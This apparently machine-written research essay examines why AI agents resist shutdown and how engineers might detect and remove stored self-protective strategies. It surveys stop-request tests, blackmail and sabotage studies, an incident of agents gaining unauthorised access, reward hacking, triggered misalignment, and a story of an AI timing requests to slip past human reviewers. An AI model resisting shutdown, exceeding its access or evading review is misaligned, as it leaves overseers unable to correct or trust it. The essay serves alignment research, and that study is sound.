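| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
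| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 |

Current models therefore usually stop when they can confirm the request. Grok 4.6 almost always did, although Grok 4 had been the most resistant model in Palisade's experiments. The two experiments differ too much to show that xAI fixed the problem, but a model family's earlier results may not hold for its later models.

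The six wordings allow a rough version of the outcome-devaluation test. One of them tells the agent that the team has cancelled the task and will not use its changes, which makes finishing worthless. In all three sets of recordings, models failed to stop less often after this message than after any other. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. We would expect this if agents carry on for the sake of the task. However, the SWE-chat rate was almost as low, at 0.4%, after a message saying that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, which does not make the task worthless. The wordings differ in several ways, so a proper test would change only the value of the outcome.

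Timing on SWE-bench suggests the same thing. The failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, and models explained more of the later failures by saying that the work was nearly finished. A general tendency to stay in operation would give a model no obvious reason to resist more as the work neared completion. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the recordings, mostly because it described fewer of the later requests as suspicious.

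When models gave reasons for not stopping, they mostly questioned the request or put the task first. Some treated the request as a reason to hurry. After a warning that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix". On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine.

However, stopping is sometimes the wrong response. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their work, where an unauthorised person might have put them. With no signature check available, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden requests and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Qwen stopped for none. Some of the models that stop most reliably when asked will therefore stop for almost anyone. If training stored this behaviour, it would be a habit of stopping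 rather than deference to the people in charge.

None of these tests changed what the models had learned to pursue. Biyani and colleagues varied the messages and the situation, so an agent might have stopped because its training favoured obeying such messages, whatever goal its search was serving.

### Imitation of stories and arguments about shutdown

Researchers have looked for imitation more directly by asking which training texts contributed to a model's statements about shutdown. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) estimates how much each training text raised the probability of a given response. In one example, the response was an early Anthropic assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down and that it enjoyed living and learning.

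According to Anthropic's summary, the most influential texts for a model with 810 million parameters merely shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines. According to the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, one of the top two results was a passage in which HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and its sequel, expresses loneliness. The other was about a man trying to survive in a desert and didn't involve AI.

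Grosse and colleagues found no texts about complex planning among the top results and concluded that imitation was the simpler explanation. They called this weak evidence against planning, because an ability to plan might come from many texts that each contribute too little to appear among the top results.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this partly to approximation errors at the scale of language models, and partly to changes in parameters not reliably corresponding to changes in behaviour. The 2023 result is now mostly of historical interest. It also concerned a model that talked about shutdown, not an agent that acted to prevent it.

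Experiments that change the training give stronger evidence. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that more training on human feedback made models more likely to say in questionnaires that they preferred to avoid shutdown. This early result suggests that such answers were encouraged by something in the later training rather than by pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

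Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked which stage of training had caused blackmail and similar behaviour in Claude 4. They considered three explanations. Training on human preferences might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training on other tasks might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AI characters. They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible.

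Part of their evidence came from changing the AI's name in a scenario that invited the model to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect what sabotage would achieve, so a subgoal derived from the scenario can't easily explain the difference. The result suggests that the model was partly continuing a story about some AI.

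They also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI characters that behaved well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not describe blackmail or the test scenarios. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning were the main source of the problem.

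For models that reason in text, however, imitation and stored strategies are less distinct than the table of tests suggests. When such a model plans, its learned expectations about what comes next determine which options it writes down, so a habit learned from fiction can become a tendency to propose certain options. That tendency would remain if the model's goal later changed.

### What behaviour cannot settle

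A model that re-derives a subgoal will often write down the steps, but this written reasoning may not distinguish between the explanations, because the argument for self-protection is also in the training text. Another of the influential texts that Grosse and colleagues found explains that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch. A model could write out this argument because it worked it out, because the argument appeared many times in its training text, or because it was already inclined to resist shutdown and the argument made a plausible justification.

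A real incident in July 2026 is limited as evidence in the same way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, so gaining access looks like a subgoal that they worked out by reasoning. Redwood Research, whose researcher took part in the investigation, adds that agents joined in although they recognised that the activity was outside their task, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Redwood also notes that the investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour.

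Every test in the table also assumes that the engineers know which goal the system is pursuing. If a system keeps copying its files after the engineers install a deferential goal, a stored strategy may have overridden the goal, but the system may also have misunderstood the goal or never adopted it. Checking the system's understanding on other tasks helps, though a system could understand the goal in every situation except the one being tested. If the copying stops, it may be because the system recognised the test. Migliarini and colleagues saw signs of this in some reasoning models and warned that it could distort their measurements.

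Even if the system cooperated fully, the tests could not distinguish between some explanations of its behaviour. A mistaken value estimate that the search never corrects leads to the same choices as a final goal, so engineers would need interpretability tools to find where in the network the preference is.

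## Finding stored strategies with interpretability tools

To distinguish a stored strategy from a final goal, engineers would have to find the network's goal input, the search that uses it, and anything that leads the search towards self-protecting steps regardless of that input. Researchers have come closest in small game-playing networks, where they have edited part of a goal, read plans as they formed, and found preferences that training built into the planning, though none of these preferences was for self-protection.

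Most of this work relies on probes, activation patching and ablation. As a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations, which later layers use. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from the activations. The network may never use that information, so researchers also change the activations and see how the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In ablation, they remove activations, often by setting them to zero.

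### Editing the goal of a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

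About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, then replaced their activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11 channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese.

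Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this point to a high value often made the network walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This is much like the retargeting that Wentworth proposed, but it worked only partly. Mini and colleagues measured the typical probability that the network assigned to each step of the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would follow a ten-step route exactly only about 3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a wrong turn. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in places the researchers had not found.

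The edits also became less effective as the chosen square got further from the route to the top right corner, so the network's old destination still influenced where it went after the edit. Adding one pattern of activations strengthened the network's tendency to go to the corner, but subtracting the same pattern did not weaken it.

The corner is only where the cheese used to be, not a convergent means, and the study does not show that the network contains a search. But an engineer who had found only the cheese channels would have been wrong to think that editing them replaced all of the network's goals.

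### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for part of a search inside the network that the chess engine Leela uses to pick moves, running it without any outside search. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The solution to each puzzle begins with Leela's first move, the opponent's reply and Leela's second move. A probe on Leela's activations predicted Leela's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

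To test whether Leela used this information, the researchers slightly changed each position, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so they could patch one square at a time from the altered position into the original. Patching the square where Leela's next move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 squares not directly involved would have lowered it only to about 37%.

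Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. They set this connection to zero, changing one number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

An earlier study of the chess network Leela did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. Leela has only ever played to win, so it may have no separate goal input. Experiments on it can therefore show more about the search than about what happens when the goal changes.

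### How a Sokoban network forms a plan

Researchers understand planning best in the type of Sokoban agent that walks in loops to gain computing time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off each square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When a path turned out to be blocked, the agent switched to another. As in the earlier Sokoban study, the plans improved when the agent had extra time before moving.

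The researchers then checked that the agent acted on these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added activations that meant "never" along the short route and activations for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When added in the agent's final layer, these activations made it solve 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second by the long route. Random activations of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of the levels, respectively.

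*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plan can be read directly from individual channels, without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned movements. High activation on a square in a "down" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go down. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

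The network builds a plan by first marking steps next to the boxes and targets, then extending each path a little at a time. If a path runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it and erases it, so another path can replace it. If two paths lead away from the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both paths stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

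The earlier study of this network found no mechanism for comparing plans by their value. The competition between paths is a simple mechanism of that kind, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activations work somewhat like estimates of value. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning.

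This network also has something like a goal input, in the channels that mark where the targets are. The planner can handle any arrangement of targets, so it accepts many goals of one type. It was not trained on other types of goal, such as keeping boxes away from the targets.

### Preferences built into the planning process

The agent loses points for every step, so short routes are better. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network favors short paths through timing rather than by giving longer paths a lower value in its path channels. The network extends paths by only a few squares in each round of computation, so a short path usually connects a box to a target before a long one does, and then suppresses the longer path. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

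Training therefore stored the preference for short routes in the speed at which paths grow. It similarly stored a preference for straight routes by making the connections that continue a path in the same direction stronger than those that turn it. These preferences affect the plan for any arrangement of targets, and the network does not derive them from the target squares. If engineers wanted the agent to take long routes, editing the channels for the targets would not help, because the connections that extend the paths would still favour short ones.

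This is good evidence that training can store a preference in a search itself. However, the preference for short routes was useful throughout training, and self-protection might not be. Preferring short routes is also much simpler than recognising and resisting a correction.

Leela's preference for safe moves affects a different stage. Sandmann and colleagues examined the puzzles where the network found the winning move and then abandoned it. In 63.4% of them, the winning move ranked first until the last step of the final layer. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. The preference therefore affected the choice of move rather than the value estimate.

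A stored tendency toward self-protection could affect an AI system in the same way. Engineers might find a plan to accept a correction, but the tendency could replace that plan just before the system acts. They would have to examine both the plan and the path from the plan to the action.

### Applying these methods to language models

Language models are harder to study. Taufeeque and colleagues note that modern AI agents appear to reason, but they consider it unresolved whether these agents internally optimize a goal. They also point out that studies such as Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku explain only how a model arrived at its response to a particular prompt. An explanation based on the network's connections, like the one for Sokoban, applies to every input. To identify a stored strategy from individual prompts, researchers would have to repeat the analysis for many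 goals and find the same cause each time.

Some findings from language models resemble Leela's abandoned solutions. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the middle layers of a model contained the correct answer but later layers overrode it. In one case the prompt contained false examples, and in another the model tended to agree with the user.

A search in a language model might also look different from one in a game-playing agent. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out that a transformer can't reuse a routine within a single forward pass, so it has to learn a separate copy for each point where it needs that routine. A strategy that influences planning at several points might therefore be stored in several copies, even in a model that can reason in writing.

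They also note that a search may work with constraints instead of complete plans. A person arranging a long trip will probably have to book a flight and get to the airport wherever they are going, so they can settle those steps before comparing itineraries. A tool that looks for a list of candidate plans would miss this kind of search. A strategy could also naturally be stored as a constraint that applies to many goals, such as "The server must stay online."

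### A detection procedure

The following procedure is inferred from the definitions of a stored strategy and a re-derived subgoal, and uses methods from the studies of game-playing networks. No one appears to have carried out all of it. Suppose engineers want to find out why the stock-management system still tries to copy its files before maintenance.

1. They confirm the goal input by swapping it. They copy the suspected goal input from a run in which the system is scheduling deliveries into a run in which it is writing a report. The system should start scheduling deliveries, and do it well.
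2. They show the system the same maintenance notice under many goals, including several deferential ones. They also run each goal without the notice.
3. They look for components that respond to the notice by about the same amount under every goal.
4. They check whether each component acts before the system has worked out how the maintenance would affect its goal.
5. They remove each component while the system has a deferential goal, then measure how often it resists and how well it does its ordinary work. They compare the results with those of removing random components of the same size.

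For the third step, let a be a component's activation and G the goal. The component's response to the notice is

r(G) = a(notice, G) − a(no notice, G)

If a component is part of the reasoning that leads from the goal to resistance, r should be large when the goal is to finish a report and small when the goal is deferential. If it belongs to a stored strategy that doesn't depend on the goal, r should be similar under both goals. The table gives invented results for four components. With all components in place, the system resists in 60% of runs under the deferential goal and completes 90% of its ordinary tasks.

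| Component | r with a report to finish | r with a deferential goal | Runs with resistance after removal | Ordinary tasks completed after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 60% | 88% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8% | 55% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5% | 89% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |

Of the four components, only C looks like a stored strategy. A probably computes how maintenance would delay the report. B may represent the fact that maintenance is coming, which is information the system also needs for its ordinary work. D responds to the notice but has no effect on resistance.

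In the fourth step, timing alone can't rule out a stored strategy. A proposal tendency should act early, before the system has computed any consequences, but Leela's preference for safe moves took effect late, after the look-ahead had found the right answer. The engineers could learn more by changing the computed consequences, patching in activations from a run in which maintenance does no harm to the system's work. If the component then stops responding, it was probably carrying the result of a calculation. If it keeps responding, it doesn't depend on that calculation.

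| Overall result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Swapping the suspected goal input changes only some of the system's plans | The engineers have found only part of the goal, or the system has several goals |
| The swap works, and resistance stops under every deferential goal | The resistance was a re-derived subgoal, or any stored strategy is too weak to matter in these tests |
| Resistance continues until the engineers remove one component, and ordinary work hardly suffers | Training stored a strategy, and the component is an important part of it |
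| Removing the component stops both resistance and much of the ordinary work | The component has a more general function, or the strategy shares parts with it |
| No single removal makes a difference | The strategy is spread out or has backups, or the engineers are looking in the wrong place |

The third result could also arise if the component had a second goal, like the maze network, which had both the cheese and the corner as goals. Blocking the copying would help distinguish a second goal from a mere tendency to propose copying, because only a system with the second goal should then look for other ways to keep the old version running.

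### When a strategy has no single location

Removing one component at a time can fail if the network stores the strategy in several copies. Suppose there are three, and each independently leads the system to propose copying in 90% of runs. With all three in place, the system proposes copying in 99.9% of runs. Removing any one lowers this only to 99%, so each would seem unimportant. Engineers would have to remove all three together to see the effect, and 100 candidate components contain 161,700 possible groups of three. It may be quicker to start by removing all the components that pass the third step, then restore them one by one.

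Sandmann and colleagues avoided this problem by changing a late layer's activations as a whole, instead of looking for individual components, to make Leela respond less to threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 it had previously got wrong but failed 129 it had previously solved. The random changes they tried for comparison helped much less. This shows that a preference for safety caused many of the errors. But the researchers could not describe how the network implements this preference, and the new failures suggest that the change also affected positions where caution was right.

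Some preferences may have no activations of their own. The Sokoban network prefers short routes because of the speed at which paths grow, so it has no separate "short is better" activation to switch off. A planner could favour staying in operation for a similar reason. If nearly all its training plans kept the system running from start to finish, the planner might be slower to extend plans that include a shutdown. Other plans would then be ready first and suppress them. Such a system would resist correction, or at least fail to accept it, even if no component responded to the maintenance notice in the way the third step requires. Engineers could look for this by measuring whether the system takes longer to form plans that include a shutdown than equally good plans that don't.

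A negative result is weak evidence that a strategy is absent. NicholasKees and janus warn that researchers often start with a broad hypothesis but test a narrower one, for example that a network stores something in the form their probe can read. They recommend tools that collect many observations over experiments that answer a single yes-or-no question when researchers don't yet know which form to look for.

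### Recognising a threat without resisting it

A component that becomes active whenever someone plans to shut the system down may only detect the plan, which a deferential system also has to do. NicholasKees and janus expect that a search could do much of its preparation without using its target. For example, the Sokoban network has to represent where the walls are, however the targets are arranged. Most components that ignore the goal probably do ordinary work like this rather than store instrumental strategies.

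A probe may also detect something other than what its name suggests. For example, researchers trained probes to read "king safety" from AlphaZero, but such a probe might be responding to the number of pieces on the board, which tends to vary with king safety. A probe for "shutdown" might likewise respond to urgent wording. This was a practical concern in the Sokoban studies, where Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's next action in 53.2% of cases by editing the channels for its own movement, but in only 20.7% by using a probe for the same movement. They attribute the difference to the probes including channels that merely varied along with the plan.

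Engineers can learn more by activating the component when nobody has announced any maintenance. If the system then saves its work and waits, the component probably represents an expectation of shutdown. If the system starts copying itself to another server under every goal, including deferential ones, the component probably biases it toward resisting shutdown.

The effect of removing the component is harder to interpret. NicholasKees and janus ask whether anyone could make a network believe that 2 + 2 = 5 without ruining its arithmetic. A system's expectation of a shutdown is similarly tied to what it knows about dates, servers and the people it works for. If engineers erased that expectation, the system would stop resisting simply because it no longer knew there was anything to resist.

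A better experiment would leave the expectation in place and cut only its connection to the choice of plan. The work on Leela suggests that this is possible in principle, because Jenner and colleagues blocked information from passing between two squares without erasing it from the square where it started. In the stock-management system, engineers would look for the connection through which expecting maintenance leads the system to consider copying itself. They would then cut it and check whether the system can still report when the maintenance will happen and what it will change. If it can, and it no longer tries to copy itself, they have probably found the stored strategy and not just the system's knowledge of the threat.

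### Harmful plans made from harmless steps

Resistance might also arise without any component that favours it. Some alignment researchers argue similarly against the idea that developers can make a system honest by training it to avoid deceptive thoughts. Deceiving its operators would often help a system reach its goal. This is a fact about the world, and a system good at discovering useful facts has many ways to discover it.

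In a deliberately fanciful story that illustrates the argument, an AI system designs biology experiments and sends them to a laboratory that people run. Training has made it drop any line of thought that comes close to deceiving them. The system notices that long instructions lead to long delays. This is because people review the instructions, but the system can't think about that directly, since it drops thoughts about avoiding review. A general routine for unblocking stalled work then restates the problem as an abstract graph, a format the system also uses for strategy games and network routing. The system solves the graph problem by brute force and translates the solution back into a plan that gets the instructions past the reviewers by sending about a dozen small requests first, then the long instructions on a particular weekday.

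Each of the system's routines is useful for other work, and none is deceptive by itself. Developers could not remove its ability to reframe a problem, for example, without making the system much less capable. If a system resisted correction this way, the detection procedure might find no component that responded to the maintenance notice under every goal. Removing any one routine might stop the resistance, but it would also make the system worse at ordinary work.

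One commenter replied that the system in the story had a real goal of solving its technical problem but only reflexes against deception. A system with an equally strong goal of being honest would use its general abilities to notice when a plan might mislead people and to find clearer ways of explaining itself. Another commenter found such a system more worrying, because it might decide for itself what was helpful and carry on after someone told it to stop. The first commenter agreed that this was a danger with almost any goal that did not include accepting correction. How to give a system such a goal reliably remained an open question.

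Another suggestion was to have the system rate whole plans, and rate them poorly if they involve deception. A plan to find a loophole in the rule against deception would also get a poor rating, so the system would not look for loopholes, although it might find one by accident. The commenter recognised that the ratings could fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem, such as the abstract graph, but hoped that a system could learn to translate each plan back into ordinary terms and check it again. In a similar reply, someone pointed out that deception is a relation between a system and a person, so a planner could avoid it as it avoids other bad consequences.

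These replies would put the restraint in the system's goals. This is consistent with the original argument, in which a system could safely consider whether to deceive people if the correct answer, given its goals, were no. A deferential goal is meant to make the correct answer no, so the argument is a greater problem for systems that still have their old goals than for systems that engineers have successfully retargeted. A stored strategy is a different problem because it can lead to resistance even when the correct answer is no.

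However, both problems can occur together in the inner calls, which still have narrow goals after retargeting, such as protecting a draft. If engineers had removed the tendency to propose copying, an inner call might use general problem-solving to protect the draft another way, perhaps by scheduling a program that restarts the server. This would matter less if the outermost call checked each plan against the deferential goal. Engineers could test for it by repeating the fifth step with the maintenance described in unfamiliar terms, such as a scheduling problem in which one process has to end early. If the system accepts ordinary maintenance notices but avoids ending the process, removing the stored strategy has left another source of resistance in place.

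A system good enough at deception might also hide its goals from interpretability tools. One proposed remedy is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that engineers can examine goals as they form, before the system can conceal them. This would be very expensive for a large model, but Bush and colleagues did something similar with a small Sokoban agent. They examined versions of it saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could read its plans well. With similar records for a larger system, engineers could check whether it began to respond to interruptions before it could work out why they mattered. If it did, the response probably did not begin as a conclusion the system had reached by reasoning and then stored.

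## Removing stored strategies once the goal has been changed

Suppose engineers have given the stock-management system a deferential goal, but it still tries to copy its files before maintenance, and tests suggest that training stored this habit in its search. The engineers could keep training the system under its new goal, delete the habit, or train a new system using what they have learned. With a later system, they could also set the goal repeatedly during training instead of only at the end.

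| Remedy | What engineers must be able to find | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retarget repeatedly during training | The goal input, even while the search is still forming | One training run, plus frequent inspection |
| Keep training after retargeting | Tasks that bring the strategy out | Usually a small part of a training run |
| Delete the strategy | The strategy itself, or examples of what it does | Little for a direct edit, but possibly most of a training run if they copy the result into a fresh network |
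| Train a new system | The part of training that produced the strategy | Up to a full training run for each attempt |

### Setting the goal during training

Wentworth suggested retargeting the system during training so that it would not become misaligned before engineers changed its goal. If this also worked for stored strategies, the system would store only strategies that suit the intended goal.

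Gradient descent strengthens whatever raises the training score, and the goal input affects that score only through the plans the search produces. Suppose developers install a deferential goal but still score the system only on finished reports. A stored tendency to block corrections would then raise the score, and by more than before, because the goal no longer leads the search to block them by itself. Each retargeting would reset the goal input but leave that tendency in place. Frequent retargeting could therefore make the problem worse unless developers also change what they reward.

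In a related experiment, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly released reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution, a written set of rules that included avoiding harm. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 120 steps, the models with constitution training gave harmful answers nearly as often as the model without it. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, the extra reward did not reduce cheating. A constitution is not a goal input, but teaching good principles in one part of training evidently did not cancel a reward for breaking them in another.

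Even if the score matches the goal, solving recursive subproblems would still train the system to acquire things. An inner call that looks for last month's figures needs access to the database whether or not the outermost call has a deferential goal. If each task involves 50 inner calls and operators intervene in one task in 100, the search makes 5,000 inner calls for every intervention, and nearly all of them train the system just as they would have under the old goal. The system could learn exceptions from the interventions, such as not renewing a password that an operator has revoked. Retargeting during training is therefore more likely to change when the system uses a stored strategy than to prevent training from storing it.

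Some evidence suggests that the purpose a model is given during training affects what it learns from the same behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, also became misaligned in other ways. But models whose training prompts presented hacking as acceptable showed about as little misalignment as models that never learned to hack. Training models on documents that taught them hacking was acceptable did not have this effect, although the models expressed that belief when questioned. A goal that engineers keep active throughout training resembles the prompts more than the documents.

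Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that such prompts give only limited protection. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under an instruction to act as a malicious assistant. Afterwards, the model behaved well without instructions, but gave misaligned answers when they told it to be "a direct, honest assistant".

Retargeting a system early also requires it to have learned the concepts its developers want it to pursue. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* pointed out that a young system has not yet learned them, and suggested that a good sandbox (an isolated test environment) might get it safely through this period. A sandbox limits the damage the system can do, but it does not prevent training from storing strategies in the meantime. Gathering resources is useful from the start and is probably easier to learn than a concept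 like the user's intention, so the system could well learn it first.

### Further training under the new goal

If the system copies its files during further training and scores worse as a result, gradient descent can weaken the tendency to copy them. It can't correct the tendency if no training task brings it out. Many training methods shrink every parameter slightly at each step, so an unused strategy might still fade, but slowly. If each step removes one part in 100,000 of a parameter and nothing else changes it, halving it takes about 69,000 steps. Parameters that the system also needs for ordinary work would not fade.

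*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes two versions of a language model that developers had trained to behave better. Further training on harmless, unrelated data moved both back towards the original model's behaviour, while their scores on a test of scientific knowledge recovered. This was a single run, but it suggests that the most recently learned behaviour may be the first to wear off. In a retargeted system, unrelated training could therefore remove the newly learned acceptance of correction rather than the older stored strategy.

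Training that directly rewards different behaviour can work much faster. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned from people to respect a rule, then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Networks that trained only on their newest experience broke the rule more than 99% of the time after at most five further encounters with each situation, while those that also kept training on all their old data almost never broke it.

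If developers reward a retargeted system for accepting corrections, it may quickly learn to accept them. But developers often mix old data into new training to preserve a model's skills. That data could also preserve the system's strategy of keeping itself running, because it would include tasks in which doing so had helped it succeed.

Results with language models are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that some effects of training on documents about a model's principles persist through later reinforcement learning, while others tend to disappear when developers train the model to reason. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of conflicting data erased such effects, and other work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly. These studies concern behaviour that developers added on purpose. Convergent strategies may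 last longer, because ordinary tasks continue to reward them.

A behaviour can also survive without showing up in normal tests. The maths-problem experiment follows work from 2024 by Hubinger and others on behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found similar triggers that nobody had planned. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Then they trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the misaligned answers almost disappeared. But when they asked for answers formatted as Python strings, as in the insecure-code training data, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

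The order of training seems to matter a lot. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of data into a set that was 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when the cue was present and fewer than 0.4% when it was absent. The mixture mainly taught the model when to misbehave, whereas training on good data afterwards removed most of the misbehaviour. This is another reason not to mix old tasks into the new training unless developers first correct the scoring of those tasks.

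The 0.41% rate comes from answers to questions, not actions by a planning system. But if a tendency to copy files survived at the same rate, a system that received 1,000 maintenance notices would still copy itself about four times. Engineers checking whether the tendency is gone should therefore include notices in the exact format used in the old training.

Old training can also leave traces in a model's reasoning after the behaviour has changed. By the end of the maths-problem experiment, the models with constitution training preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without that training. A system that has learned to accept correction might similarly keep giving reasons to resist before it accepts, which would be a sign that the old strategy still had some effect.

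### Deleting the strategy

If engineers have located the strategy, they can try to edit it out. One commenter on Wentworth's essay asked whether anyone could edit a search the way ROME edits facts. ROME finds where a model stores a fact and changes it, for example by changing the stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Whether a search can be edited this way remains an open question.

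Engineers who can't locate the strategy could use unlearning, which trains a model to lose a particular ability while keeping the rest. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how long the results last. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another model, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. This is the best possible result for unlearning that works only on outputs.

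Next, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, so the ability had still been in its parameters. A third network, which started from random parameters and also learned to copy the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The researchers found the same pattern when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

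Distillation means training one network to copy another's outputs. Lee and colleagues showed that it also helps without an oracle. They applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then distilled the result into a fresh network, which behaved like the edited model but relearned the deleted ability much more slowly.

Starting from random parameters is expensive, so they also tried damaging the edited network and repairing it by distillation. If θ stands for the edited network's parameters and N for random noise, the damaged network has the parameters

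(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6, each parameter keeps 40% of its value. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more computing to repair the network. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% of the computing.

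Ordinary unlearning methods would probably leave much of a stored strategy recoverable. Further training on tasks with crashes and lost connections might be enough to bring it back, even without a deliberate attack. Distillation would slow this down but not rule it out, since a system can learn a strategy it has never stored, just as a model never trained on Korean can eventually learn it.

Distillation also copies whatever behaviour remains. If the edited system still proposes copying its files in 1% of its answers about maintenance, the fresh network will tend to learn that too.

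A more serious problem is that distillation copies the retargeted network's outputs but not its internal goal. The fresh network has to develop its own search and goal input, and several different goals could produce the same outputs on the distillation data. For example, the network might learn to accept correction only in situations like those in the data. Engineers would have removed the stored strategy but brought back the inner alignment problem that retargeting was meant to solve, so they would have to find and check the goal input again in the new network.

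### Training a new system

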